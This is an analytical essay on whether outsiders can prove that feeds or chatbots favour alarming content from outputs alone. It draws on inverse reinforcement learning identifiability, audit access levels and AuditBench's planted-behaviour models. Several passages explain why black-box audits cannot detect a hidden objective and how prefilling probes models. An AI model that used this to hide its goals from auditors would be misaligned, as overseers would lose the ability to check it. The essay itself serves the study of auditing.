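# Whether an AI system's bias toward public anxiety can be shown from its outputs alone

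## What is being claimed, and what counts as output

Recommender systems, automated alert systems and chatbots supply much of what people now read about the dangers around them. A recommender system is software that picks and orders posts, videos or articles for each user, as in a social media feed. Critics often accuse these systems of a bias toward public anxiety, meaning roughly that they show, send or write more alarming material than they should. Most of the critics are outsiders who can see what a system produces but not its code, its training data or the company's records. What they can prove depends on the exact accusation and on whether they can give the system their own inputs or only watch it.

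Suppose a user of a social network logs the top posts in their home feed for a month and finds that seven in ten are alarming, with reports of burglaries, disease outbreaks, layoffs and floods. The company does not say what it trained the ranking to do. The log records the system's outputs, meaning anything it visibly produces, such as a ranking, a decision, an alert or a text. From the log, the user concludes that the company has built a system for frightening people. That conclusion combines several claims, and the log supports some of them much better than others.

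### Three claims

The least ambitious claim, the disparity claim, is that the outputs contain more anxious material than a stated baseline, meaning the set they are compared with. Whether there is an excess depends heavily on the baseline. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compared causes of death in the United States in 2023 with the attention that news media gave to each. According to the figures that Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) takes from that comparison, terrorism kills fewer than 0.001% of Americans but took up 18% of the death-related coverage in the *New York Times*, while heart disease kills 29% and took up 4.1%. A feed that drew its posts at random from that coverage would show a huge excess of terrorism relative to the mortality statistics, but none relative to the newspaper. A critic who says only that the feed "has too much alarming material" has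 not stated a baseline, so no one could confirm the claim from a log.

The stronger, causal claim is that the system produces the excess, rather than its users or the available material. The random-draw feed shows a disparity when compared with mortality, but the ranking did not cause it, because the material was already alarming when it arrived. Users can also create a disparity by choosing whom to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that many studies link a post's emotional intensity to its engagement (measured user reactions such as clicks, replies, reposts and viewing time) without controlling for who follows whom. Emotional posts may do well because people chose to follow emotional accounts. They cite YouTube as a cautionary case, where many observers suspected that recommendations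 drew viewers toward extreme channels, but later studies found that viewers often arrived through outside links and their own subscriptions.

The causal claim can be read most clearly as a prediction that the share of anxious posts would fall if the baseline ranking replaced the current one, with the same users, follows and available posts. But users and rankings also change each other over time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that blaming either negative users or an algorithm that rewards negativity is a false choice, since the two react to each other; American politicians, for instance, became less civil online because uncivil posts won attention. Swapping the rankings for one afternoon would miss this, because people wrote that afternoon's posts for the old ranking. The ranking has also adapted to its users. *Rabble-Rousers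 in the New King's Court* (2025) cites the argument, made by former Twitter scientists among others, that algorithmic effects are deceptively hard to measure because the algorithms learn from user preferences. The causal claim therefore needs a time span as well as a baseline, since the immediate effect of a swap may be quite different from the effect once everyone has adjusted.

The objective claim, which is the one the user with the log had in mind, is that the system's objective (the quantity it works to increase) gives anxiety weight of its own, beyond its usefulness for something else such as engagement. For social media feeds, engagement is always a rival explanation. According to Narayanan, the primary objective of almost every platform's recommendation algorithm is to rank posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The company may care about revenue and about users coming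 back, but it has no good way to connect those goals to the choice of a single post, so it uses engagement as a proxy. If alarming posts attract more replies, such a ranking promotes them even though its formula has no term for anxiety. Replacing that ranking with a chronological feed would reduce the alarm, so the causal claim would be true, but the objective claim would still be false.

Users might even want the excess in such a case. Milli and colleagues note that someone may prefer the more emotional posts from the accounts they follow and have no direct way to filter for them. Twitter made a similar distinction in 2021, when it released a study of political content on its home timeline. Twitter wrote that the study identified what the timeline amplified, but that establishing why was "a significantly more difficult question to answer".

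The two claims call for different remedies, even though the reader of an alarming feed may be equally badly off whichever is true. If the alarm is only a by-product of engagement, a company can reduce it by changing which reactions count. That change would leave part of the problem in place if the objective rewards anxiety directly.

An objective may also give weight to anxiety without producing a visible excess of it, because every available post is equally alarming or because a separate filter later removes the worst ones. A calm feed therefore does not refute the objective claim. The objective claim does not imply any motive, since engineers can build such an objective by accident. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue strongly for audits based on inputs and outputs, but concede that such audits "cannot speak to the intentions of AI developers".

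### What "public anxiety" can refer to

Anxiety may be expressed by the content or felt by the reader. A dry report of a bank failure can frighten readers badly, and a stranger's panic over an exam may only amuse them. When Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023, they asked participants two questions about each tweet: how anxious its author was, and how anxious the tweet made them feel. They also asked GPT-4, a language model, the first question as a check on the participants' answers. They predicted that Twitter's engagement-based timeline would contain more expressed anxiety than a chronological one but leave readers less anxious, reasoning that pleasant feelings bring people back and that platforms keep the rankings that do this. Both measures rose, contrary to the second half of the prediction, and measuring only the content would not have shown the increase in readers'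 anxiety.

"Public anxiety" can also mean how worried a population is, such as a town or a country. This can't be measured from any single post. An alarming flood alert may lower anxiety if it persuades people that somebody is watching the river. A feed may raise anxiety among people who never open it but talk to those who do.

A different meaning of bias toward public anxiety is a tendency to follow what the public fears instead of measured risk. The two often differ. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes research in which experts tended to have a more nuanced view of risks, while members of the public were more likely to feel a generalised dread of unfamiliar or abstract technological threats. An alert system that sends ten warnings about terrorism for each one about heart disease may have this bias even if every warning is in flat official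 prose. A feed full of panicked posts about an approaching hurricane may have none of it, despite the anxiety the posts express. Deaths are a debatable measure of risk, though. Ara accepts that public alarm about terrorism and murder justifies discussing them, and objects only to the size of the imbalance. Anyone who alleges this kind of bias has to defend a measure of risk as well as count the warnings.

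These differences limit what outputs can show. Raters can judge expressed anxiety from the outputs alone, but measuring fear-following also requires a table of risks. Felt anxiety and population anxiety are facts about people, and no collection of posts contains them. A critic who infers from a log of posts that a feed makes its readers anxious is assuming something about how words affect feelings. That assumption may well be reasonable, but it needs evidence from outside the log.

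### Training objective and learned objective

"The system's objective" is ambiguous too. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusted the system to increase or reduce, such as the error in its predictions of clicks. The learned objective is the goal, if any, that best describes what the trained system pursues. The two can differ because a system can learn an unintended goal that fits its training data and produces undesired outputs only in new situations, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

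Similarly, suppose a company trains a feed's ranking system purely on clicks, and in the training data alarming words nearly always went with clicks. The system might learn to promote alarming words even where they no longer attract clicks. The objective claim would then be false of the training objective but true of the learned one. The "if any" in the definition matters here because many feeds combine several click and reply predictions using a formula that engineers wrote by hand, and it is not obvious that such a system has a goal beyond what the formula specifies. How often the two objectives diverge in practice is a large empirical question.

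### What an auditor can do with outputs alone

An auditor here is anyone, such as a regulator, academic or journalist, who tests a system methodically from a position they can describe. "Outputs alone" can describe at least three such positions.

In passive observation the auditor records outputs without choosing the inputs. The user with the log did this. On a larger scale, so did Milli and colleagues when they had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the personalised ranking would have shown them. The participants came with their own histories and follows, and the researchers took these as they were. A passive observer sees the posts at the top and usually not the pool from which the ranking drew them, which is awkward, since the pool is one of the rival explanations for the alarm. (These researchers dealt with part of the problem by also collecting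 each participant's chronological timeline.)

Query access also lets an auditor choose inputs and see the resulting outputs, but not see inside the system. Auditors can put questions to a chatbot directly, while for a feed they usually use sock puppets, which are programs that pose as users. One account might follow health agencies and another crime reporters, so that the auditor can compare what each receives. Cen and Alur liken this kind of access to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. They regard it as the minimum for a meaningful audit, partly because it yields evidence about the system actually in use. However, auditors seldom control all the inputs. On a feed, they decide how the puppet behaves but not what everyone else posts. There are also far too many possible inputs to try. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*,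 warn that auditors must therefore use rules of thumb about which inputs are relevant, so the findings partly reflect the auditors' own choices.

For systems that write text, an auditor is in a still stronger position with both query access and control over how the text is sampled. A language model produces an answer piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the most likely pieces. Another technique is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the answer and the model continues. If a chatbot answers calmly about a new virus, an auditor can start its reply with "What worries me most is" and read what comes next. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of language models with planted behaviours for auditors to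 find, separates such techniques from ordinary chat, in which the auditor can only write instructions and messages and continue the conversation. Its techniques also include having the model write the user's next message or continue raw text outside the chat format. An answer obtained in these ways is still an output, but no ordinary user would have received it, so it is better evidence of what the model can produce than of what it does produce for the public.

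Outsiders are losing some of this control. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set the temperature or prefill the answer can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. Prefilling also fails on Claude Fable 5.1, according to the company's guide *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. OpenAI notes in *Create chat completion* that support for request settings can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. An outside auditor of several current systems can therefore do little more than send prompts and read the replies.

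All three positions are black-box, meaning the auditor uses only the system's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) or its internal activity. Casper and colleagues class access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words as grey-box, which falls between the two, so an auditor with these probabilities has more than outputs.

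The value of the extra access depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access each had. One task, close in form to testing a disparity claim, was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger auditing network improved these estimates more than deeper access did. Access to the internals was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Outputs can therefore be good evidence of a disparity, provided they are the model's real responses to the queries.

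### Four posts

A small example shows why the objective claim is harder to settle than the disparity claim. A feed has four posts to rank, each with a predicted engagement, *e*, and an anxiety score, *a*, both from 0 to 10. The anxiety score measures how much anxiety raters find in the content.

| Post | Predicted engagement *e* | Anxiety *a* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
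| D | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the system gives each post the score *w*·*e* + *v*·*a*, where *e* measures engagement and *a* measures anxiety, and ranks posts from highest score to lowest. The weights *w* and *v* set how much each counts; neither is negative, and at least one is above zero. The objective claim is that *v* is above zero.

A system that ranks by engagement alone (*w* = 1, *v* = 0) gives the posts scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2. One that ranks by anxiety alone (*w* = 0, *v* = 1) gives them the same scores. With three parts engagement to one part anxiety, the scores are 32, 24, 16 and 8. The order is A, B, C, D in all three cases. Any weights with a positive sum produce this order, because *e* equals *a* for every post and each score is therefore (*w* + *v*)·*e*. An auditor who sees only this ranking can report that the most alarming post came first, but *v* is not identifiable from it, meaning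 that different values of *v* fit the ranking equally well.

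## When different objectives produce the same outputs

The four posts are a small case of an old problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who sees the optimal way of controlling a system can work out the objective behind it. In the 1970s, economists took up similar questions about inferring people's preferences from their choices. Machine-learning researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning. Many of its theorems assume an observer who has unlimited data and knows exactly how the system behaves in every situation. Collecting more outputs cannot resolve an ambiguity that remains even for this observer.

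### From behaviour to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that makes a series of choices) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its situation at any moment is a state. In each state it picks an action, which affects the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much rewards lose value with delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted reward.

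A feed fits this description reasonably well. The state is the user's history and current mood, the action is the next post, and the dynamics are how users react to posts.

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who knows the policy and the dynamics looks for a reward function under which that policy makes sense. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality by 16–24%.

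That success did not require the inferred preferences to be the travellers' real ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an inferred reward need not be true if it only helps a program copy good behaviour, but must be true if it is meant to explain what an agent is trying to achieve. The objective claim is about what the system is trying to achieve, so a reward function that predicts the feed's rankings well is not enough to support it. Even a correct reward function would describe the learned objective, because the evidence is the trained system's behaviour. Inferring the training objective from it would take a further argument.

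### The rewards that fit a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. With *d* states, such a reward function is a list *R* of *d* numbers. Let *M* be the table of chances of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and let *N* be the same table for an agent that always takes some particular action instead. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every action that could take the place of *N*,

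(*M* − *N*)(*I* − γ*M*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0,

where *I* is the identity matrix and the inequality must hold in every state. The product (*I* − γ*M*)⁻¹*R* lists the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. Multiplying by *M* − *N* compares the place where the policy sends the agent next with the place where the other action would send it. The condition therefore amounts to saying that no single departure from the policy pays.

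Each line of the condition is a linear inequality in the rewards. An observation rules out only the reward functions that violate at least one of these inequalities.

In a simplified example, a feed's user is either calm or on edge, and the system can either keep that mood or flip it. (No real feed has such reliable control.) An auditor sees that the system always puts calm users on edge and always leaves the others on edge. For this policy, the matrix condition requires only that the reward for "on edge" be at least as large as the reward for "calm". Rewards of 0 for calm and 1 for on edge satisfy it, as do 0 and 1,000, −3 and −2, or equal rewards of 5 and 5.

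That last case, the constant reward, fits every policy in every environment, because every choice is optimal for an agent that receives the same reward whatever happens. From behaviour alone, the auditor cannot rule out that the system is indifferent to its users' mood and alarms them for no reason.

Ng and Russell call the existence of many rewards that fit the same behavior "degeneracy". They suggest picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This rule is sensible for someone who needs a working program, but dangerous for an auditor. In the example of the calm and anxious users, its simplest form would select the reward that values anxiety as highly as the permitted range allows. The auditor would then make an extreme accusation based almost entirely on the selection rule rather than the evidence.

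### Ambiguity that new environments can remove

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh call it representational because it concerns only how the reward is written down. Adding the same constant to every state's reward gives the agent the same bonus whatever it does, and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number changes only the unit, as from dollars to cents. They prove that neither operation changes which policies are optimal in any environment, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives. They also class a constant reward as representational and don't require a method to identify it, since an agent rewarded equally in every state may behave like any other agent. An auditor who accepts this exemption is assuming that the system's objective favours some outcomes over others, which seems safe enough for a commercial feed.

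The more serious kind is experimental ambiguity, in which two rewards differ but the agent behaves the same way under both in the environment observed. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid of squares that always takes a shortest path to square x. This behavior fits a reward at x alone, but it also fits an additional, smaller reward at another square, y, if the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. An experimenter who can build walls can tell which is true. In their example, one new maze reveals that y is rewarding, and another reveals that the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives some information about the relative size of the two rewards.

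An experimenter who can choose the dynamics freely needs few environments to remove all the experimental ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that the number needed grows only as log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the error allowed in each reward when rewards are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Their proof gives a procedure for inferring the agent's rewards. The experimenter pairs off the states and builds an environment in which the agent can either stay where it is or move to its state's partner. The agent's choices show which state in each pair has a reward at least as high as the other's, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this with the remaining candidates finds the best state, and a similar process finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there permanently and taking a lottery that sends it permanently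 to the best or worst state. If it accepts a 70% chance of the best state but refuses a 60% chance, the state's reward lies between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each new environment halves that interval for all the states at once. With 1,024 states and an allowed error of 0.01, the procedure takes about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the lotteries.

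The theorem has strong assumptions. The agent must be exactly optimal in every environment and keep the same reward function throughout, and the experimenter must see its entire policy. The experimenter must also be able to impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions, which Amin and Singh think is unrealistic. To apply the method to a feed, an auditor would have to offer the system a choice between keeping a user mildly bored forever and a lottery with a 70% chance of permanent contentment and a 30% chance of permanent dread.

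They therefore also study an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments. Even after trying all of them, the experimenter may find that several rewards still fit the observed behavior. If the experimenter can try only a few, they prove that always picking the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining candidates comes close to the best possible strategy. Relying on one environment can leave large errors. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, the lowest error they obtained from any single maze was above 5. An auditor of a feed is similarly limited, able to create accounts and choose what they click on but not to change how people respond to posts.

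### Two environments or two degrees of patience

In a standard problem, some optimal policy always takes a single action in each state, so the agent in these results never needs to randomise. Observed behaviour is usually noisier. According to Rawat and Rust, economists explain the noise by assuming that the agent responds to something the observer cannot see, while machine-learning researchers assume that the agent gets a bonus for randomness itself. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that with matching settings the two accounts predict exactly the same behaviour. If a feed's rankings vary in this way, we cannot tell from the rankings alone, however many we collect, whether the system shuffles its posts or responds to hidden data about its users.

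Cao and colleagues study agents that get the bonus for randomness. Such an agent takes every action with some probability and more valuable actions more often, so the frequencies carry information about how much better one action is than another. But this information still does not single out one reward function. For any choice of long-run state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. With 4 states and 3 actions, for example, a reward function consists of 12 numbers. The policy supplies only 8 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which leaves the 4 state values free.

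A system's choice reflects both the reward it brings now and the rewards it leads to later. Suppose that a feed's reward function contains a term equal to 0.9 times the user's new anxiety level minus the old level. If the discount factor γ is also 0.9, the term has no effect on what the system does, because its discounted total is the same whatever path the user's anxiety takes from a given starting level. For example, when the system raises a user's anxiety from 0 to 5 and leaves it there, the term adds 4.5 to the reward at once and then subtracts 0.5 at every later step. After discounting, those subtractions also total 4.5. The term looks like a reward for frightening people, so someone who read it in the company's code might well take it as proof of the objective claim, even though it changes none of the system's outputs.

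The cancellation fails with a different γ. At 0.5, the term still adds 4.5 for raising the user's anxiety, but the discounted later penalties total only 0.5. A less patient system with the same reward function would therefore gain a net 4 by alarming the user.

The positive result in Cao and colleagues relies on comparisons of this sort. Suppose an observer knows the policies of two randomising agents and assumes that they share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or dynamics. If the two problems are "value-distinguishing", either the policies determine the reward function up to an added constant, or no reward function fits both agents. In the second case, the observer learns that an assumption was false, perhaps that the agents share a reward function.

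To state the condition, let *w* and *u* be functions that give each state a number, and let γ and γ′ be the two discount factors. The problems are value-distinguishing if the equation

*w*(present state) − γ × expected *w*(next state) = *u*(present state) − γ′ × expected *u*(next state)

can hold for every state and action only when *w* or *u* is constant. The expected value on each side uses the dynamics of that side's problem. Each side has the form of a term that cancels in its own problem, like the anxiety term above, so the condition rules out any interesting term that cancels in both. It will normally hold if the agent's actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. It fails if they do not affect the next state at all. Near-failures are a practical worry as well, because small errors in the estimated policies can then produce large errors in the inferred reward.

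This result requires far less experimental freedom than the recipe with the lotteries, because two environments can be enough and the experimenter does not have to design them. But the observer must know how strongly the agent favours randomness. An outside auditor of a feed cannot set the system's discount factor and would have to vary the dynamics instead. One test account could return every day whatever it saw, while another could return only after seeing alarming posts. The system would have to learn this difference, and the auditor would have to know that it had.

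The objective of a system without foresight is easier to infer. If a feed considers only the user's reaction to the current page, γ is zero, and how often a randomising agent shows each post is enough to work out the differences in reward between the posts it could show that user. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that the objectives of agents with non-exponential discounting are generally harder to infer, to the point that an observer cannot learn enough to work out the agent's own optimal policy. One pattern they list gives full weight to rewards up to a cut-off and none afterwards, as would a system that counted a user's reactions over the next seven days and ignored everything later.

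### Which questions the data can answer

All these theorems are about recovering a whole reward function, but to test the objective claim, the auditor only needs to know whether anxiety has positive weight. Many different reward functions would give the same answer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for whether a source of data can answer a particular question.

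They treat the data source as a function *f*. If the true reward function is *R*, then *f*(*R*) is what an observer with unlimited data would see. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they would produce the same data. The observer can find out which group contains the true reward function but can't narrow it down any further. They treat the question as a second function, *g*, which assigns an answer to each reward function. The observer is guaranteed to be able to answer the question only if *g* has the same value throughout each group. In symbols, *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) must imply *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

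A change of units passes this test. Multiplying both weights in the feed's formula by 10 doesn't change any ranking, so the old and new weights are in the same group. It also doesn't change the answer to "does anxiety have positive weight?"

In the four-post example, a candidate reward function is a pair of weights, *w* for engagement and *v* for anxiety. The data source *f* turns the weights into a ranking, and *g* returns whether *v* is above zero. Since every allowed pair gives the same ranking, all of them fall into one group, which includes both (1, 0), where *g* returns no, and (3, 1), where it returns yes. Passively observing this feed therefore can't show whether *v* is above zero, even with another year of rankings, if the posts keep to the same pattern. The same is true without *e* = *a* whenever the more engaging of any two posts is also the more alarming, because all the allowed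 weights then put the posts in the same order.

More detailed outputs would not help the auditor distinguish the objectives. Rewarding only engagement gives each post the same score as rewarding only anxiety, so publishing the scores would not show which objective the feed uses. If the feed occasionally swapped two posts at random, and did so less often the further apart their scores were, the auditor could at best infer the sum *w* + *v* from how often swaps occurred. Even an experimenter with complete control of the dynamics would learn only how much reward each post brings, not how that reward divides between engagement and anxiety.

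*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) contains a theorem relating identifiability to features, the measured properties on which a reward depends. How much an environment can reveal about the reward depends critically on the range of feature differences among the agent's possible paths. The paper illustrates this with two grids that have the same features in different layouts, one of which leaves strictly more reward functions possible than the other. In the four-post feed, the features are *e* and *a*, and any two posts differ equally in both. To separate the weights, the posts themselves have to change so that in at least one pair, one post has more *e* and the other has more *a*.

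A passive observer may find such a pair by chance, since real feeds contain plenty of calm posts that people love and some grim ones that they ignore. An auditor with query access can submit a pair instead of waiting for one to appear.

Even so, an answer found in one environment may not hold in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on which state comes next, several common kinds of data leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old one's. An auditor who tests a feed with artificial accounts faces this problem when drawing conclusions about real users, who react differently. The simple scoring formula avoids it only under the assumption that the same two weights apply to everybody.

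### A chosen pair of posts

Suppose the auditor can add two posts of their choice to the pool. Since the unit of the score is arbitrary, we can set the weight on engagement to 1, as long as engagement has some weight. The score is then *e* + λ*a*, where λ is the weight on anxiety relative to engagement, and the objective claim is that λ is above zero.

Post P is popular and calm, with *e* = 7 and *a* = 2. Post Q is less popular and more alarming, with *e* = 5 and *a* = 6. Their scores are 7 + 2λ and 5 + 6λ, so Q ranks first only if λ is greater than 0.5. A system that ranks by engagement alone always puts P first. If Q ranks first, the auditor has therefore established the objective claim, provided the formula has this form and the figures are right.

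If P ranks first, λ could still be 0.4. A closer contest would detect a smaller weight. Suppose the calm post has *e* = 6 and *a* = 2, and the alarming one has *e* = 5.8 and *a* = 6. The alarming post now ranks first if 5.8 + 6λ > 6 + 2λ, so the threshold falls to 0.05. In general, the threshold is the calm post's lead in engagement divided by the alarming post's lead in anxiety. Ignoring ties, the two contests together have four possible results.

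| First pair: post on top | Second pair: post on top | What follows for λ |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Alarming | Above 0.5 |
| Calm | Alarming | Between 0.05 and 0.5 |
| Calm | Calm | Below 0.05 |
| Alarming | Calm | No value fits |

If a system produced the result in the last row, it could not be using a score of this form with these figures, and the auditor would have to give up this model of the system before drawing any conclusion about anxiety.

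When the calm post wins both times, λ may be zero, but it may also be 0.01. The auditor can test a third pair with a lead of 0.02 in engagement and the same gap in anxiety, which lowers the threshold to 0.005, and can keep going with smaller leads. Each win for the calm post sets only a positive upper bound on λ, so no finite series of such wins proves that λ is exactly zero. A win for the calm post in a pair with exactly equal engagement would prove it, provided λ cannot be negative, because any positive λ would put the alarming post first. But the auditor would have to know that the system's two engagement figures are exactly equal. If the calm post might be ahead by even 0.001, its win gives only another upper bound.

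In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the reward functions that let the calm post win every contest form a group that includes both λ = 0 and very small positive values, so those outputs can't show whether λ is above zero. Outputs from the second pair can show whether λ is above 0.05, except when there are ties, and that may be the better question for a regulator anyway. With λ below 0.05 and anxiety scores from 0 to 10, anxiety can add at most half a point to a post's score, which can lift it only above posts that are slightly more engaging, and whether to tolerate that is a policy question.

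Somewhat random rankings could reveal more than an upper or lower bound on λ. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the alternatives, while one standard kind of noise also reveals the distances between them, because the lower-scoring alternative ranks first more often when the scores are close. With this kind of noise, the log-odds that one post ranks above another are proportional to the gap in their scores. Suppose that over many trials the alarming post comes first 17% of the time in the first pair and 55% of the time in the second. The log-odds are about −1.6 and 0.2, a difference of 1.8. The score gaps are 4λ − 2 and 4λ − 0.2, which also differ by 1.8, so the constant of proportionality is 1. Setting 4λ − 2 equal to −1.6 gives λ = 0.1.

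The calculation depends heavily on that assumption about the noise, and many other kinds of noise would not reveal distances this way. It also treats the percentages as exact, although any finite number of trials gives only an estimate of λ, with a margin of error. A margin that includes zero also includes small positive values.

All of these tests assume that the auditor knows the *e* that the system uses. Suppose that in the second pair the system's forecast for the alarming post is 6.1 instead of 5.8. That post then outranks the calm one even with λ at zero, and the auditor reports a weight on anxiety that does not exist. The same error of 0.3 would not change the ranking in the first pair, where the calm post leads by 2 points. Detecting a small λ requires closely matched pairs, which are also the pairs where a small error in *e* is most likely to change the ranking. Outsiders seldom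 see the system's forecasts and may not know how reliably it acts on them. They also have to match the two posts on everything else the formula might reward, such as how recent they are or who wrote them, because an advantage of a fifth of a point for the alarming post on any of these would cancel the calm post's lead in the second pair.

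## When the system's beliefs and competence are unknown too

The contests between posts P and Q assume that the system is competent, in that it puts the highest-scoring post first, and that its beliefs match the auditor's. Its beliefs here are the estimates it computes about the world, such as how many replies a post will get. If the auditor knows neither the system's competence nor its beliefs, very different objectives, even opposite ones, can explain the same rankings.

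### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for people, who often act irrationally in systematic ways. It splits an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*), and tries to infer *R* from it.

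Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. A feed that shows burglaries and floods all day is therefore compatible with a reward for showing kittens, if the system is completely incompetent at pursuing it. Amin and Singh's method of observing the agent in new environments may not remove this ambiguity, because it assumes that the agent is optimal.

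The kitten theory is implausible, but other planners are harder to dismiss. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Applying −*p* to −*R* then gives the same policy as applying *p* to *R*. This means that an agent that skilfully pursues a goal behaves just like one that has the opposite goal and consistently acts against it.

A single reversed component can make a feed system designed to avoid anxiety promote it instead. Suppose one company's system scores posts by *e* + 0.6*a*. Post P (*e* = 7, *a* = 2) gets 8.2 and post Q (*e* = 5, *a* = 6) gets 8.6, so the more alarming post comes first. Another company wants to protect its readers and subtracts 0.6 for every point of anxiety, but its software has the anxiety scale upside down and reads each *a* as 10 − *a*. P gets 7 − 0.6 × 8 = 2.2 and Q gets 5 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.6. Every post scores exactly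 6 points less than at the first company, so the two systems rank any set of posts identically. An auditor can't distinguish competent pursuit of anxiety from incompetent avoidance of it, however many pairs they submit. The disparity and causal claims still hold, since readers get the same alarming feed either way.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the system's behavior does not reliably pick out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. By this measure the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, since it needs little more than two extra minus signs. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as an agent with no goal that just follows its policy, or an agent that gets a reward of 1 for following its policy. Given the policy, either takes only a few more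 lines of code.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person would be longer, because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, and it applies poorly to a ranking system whose engineers wrote its formula by hand, since the true account of such a system may be as short as any other. But the reversed account is longer by only a couple of minus signs, which is too small a difference to support an accusation. To choose between the two, an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and these cannot come from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions.

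### What we know about an engineered ranker

Unlike a person, a ranking system has a partly known planner, because engineers built it to compute scores and sort them. Contests like the one between P and Q can therefore narrow down λ, provided the auditor knows *e* and *a*.

The reply also covers the most far-fetched alternatives. A company that depends on engagement for revenue would soon notice if its feed put the dullest posts first. It might not notice a reversed anxiety scale for years if nobody there measured how readers felt. Both judgments rely on evidence about the company, which the outputs alone don't provide.

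A system may learn something surprising even when its training objective is known exactly. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays. They chose the loss function, which is the penalty for wrong predictions that training is meant to reduce, and varied how heavily it weighted the pneumonia cases. They tested whether the network's predictions were consistent with minimising that loss.

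Given what the network had learned, its confidence scores were about right for the loss function. With weight β on pneumonia cases and 1 − β on the others, the best score *s* for an image with probability γ of pneumonia satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = β/(1 − β) × γ/(1 − γ).

At β = 0.99, for example, an image with a 1% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.5. The network's scores followed this pattern closely.

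If training simply found the best feasible network for its loss function, no network trained with a different weight should do better on that loss. But after the researchers adjusted the scores, the networks trained with β = 0.7 did slightly better on the β = 0.99 loss than the networks trained on it. The gap was under half a percent, but large enough for the researchers to reject the simple account statistically. The results fit an account in which training also behaves as if some ways of learning carry a hidden penalty.

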